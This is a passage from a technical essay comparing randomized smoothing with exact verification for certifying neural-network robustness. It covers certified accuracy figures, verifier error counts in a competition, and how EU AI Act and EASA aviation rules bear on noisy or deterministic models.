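Smoothing has long had the advantage of working on networks too large for exact verifiers. Size alone is no longer a decisive reason to prefer it, since LipNeXt, the two-billion-parameter network from Hu and colleagues, has deterministic certificates, though with much lower accuracy. LipNeXt limits how much any change in its input can alter its output. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that such limits suit language models poorly, because they apply to distances between embeddings rather than changes of words, and because they prevent the sharply focused attention that these models need.

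For small pictures and changes to every pixel, exact proofs can certify more pictures than smoothing. Ladner and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 network trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN proved that it classifies 66.0% of test pictures correctly when each pixel can change by up to 2/255. An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 0.43 to cover the same changes. Sun and colleagues certified 57.0% with standard smoothing at the slightly larger radius of 0.5. For changes of up to 8/255, another network reached 35.5%, while smoothing certified at most 6.7% at a comparable radius. But exact proofs can be slow. For the first network, 6.6% of pictures were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

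Smoothing can issue false certificates, but exact verifiers make mistakes too. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result out of more than 3,000, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. These counts include invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Developers can fix these bugs, but users don't know in advance how many remain. With smoothing, the engineer can choose the error rate. A long-term goal of the competition is to require proofs that a separate program can check.

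### What regulators ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle." Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and, where appropriate, take measures against adversarial examples. The article doesn't require determinism or formal proofs. Consistent performance most naturally means a stable level of accuracy, which a noisy system can have even if its individual answers vary. Its provider would need to run it enough times to know what accuracy to declare.

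The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning concentrates on models that stop learning before approval. The agency asks applicants to show that the trained model is robust and stable, meaning that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. Stability is hard for a noisy model to show because its output can change even when the input stays the same, though the guidance doesn't explicitly ban randomness. If Gaussian noise is added to the output, the change has no guaranteed limit. An applicant would have to use bounded noise, fix the random values in advance, or persuade the regulator to accept a limit that holds only with some probability.

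Fixed networks can already meet some of these demands. Collins Aerospace gave the competition three networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Seven tools settled all 62 problems, including whether the estimate stays stable when sensor readings change by up to 40%.

Aviation regulators set probabilistic safety targets for an aircraft's systems as a whole. A failure that could destroy a large aircraft must have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. For software, however, regulators rely mainly on a strict development process, so it is unclear how they would treat a deliberately random component.

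If the score in the earlier example had to meet that target with one decision per hour, σ would have to fall from 0.1 to about 0.033. An engineer can calculate this for such a simple system, but showing by sampling that the system meets the target would take about three billion trials without a failure.
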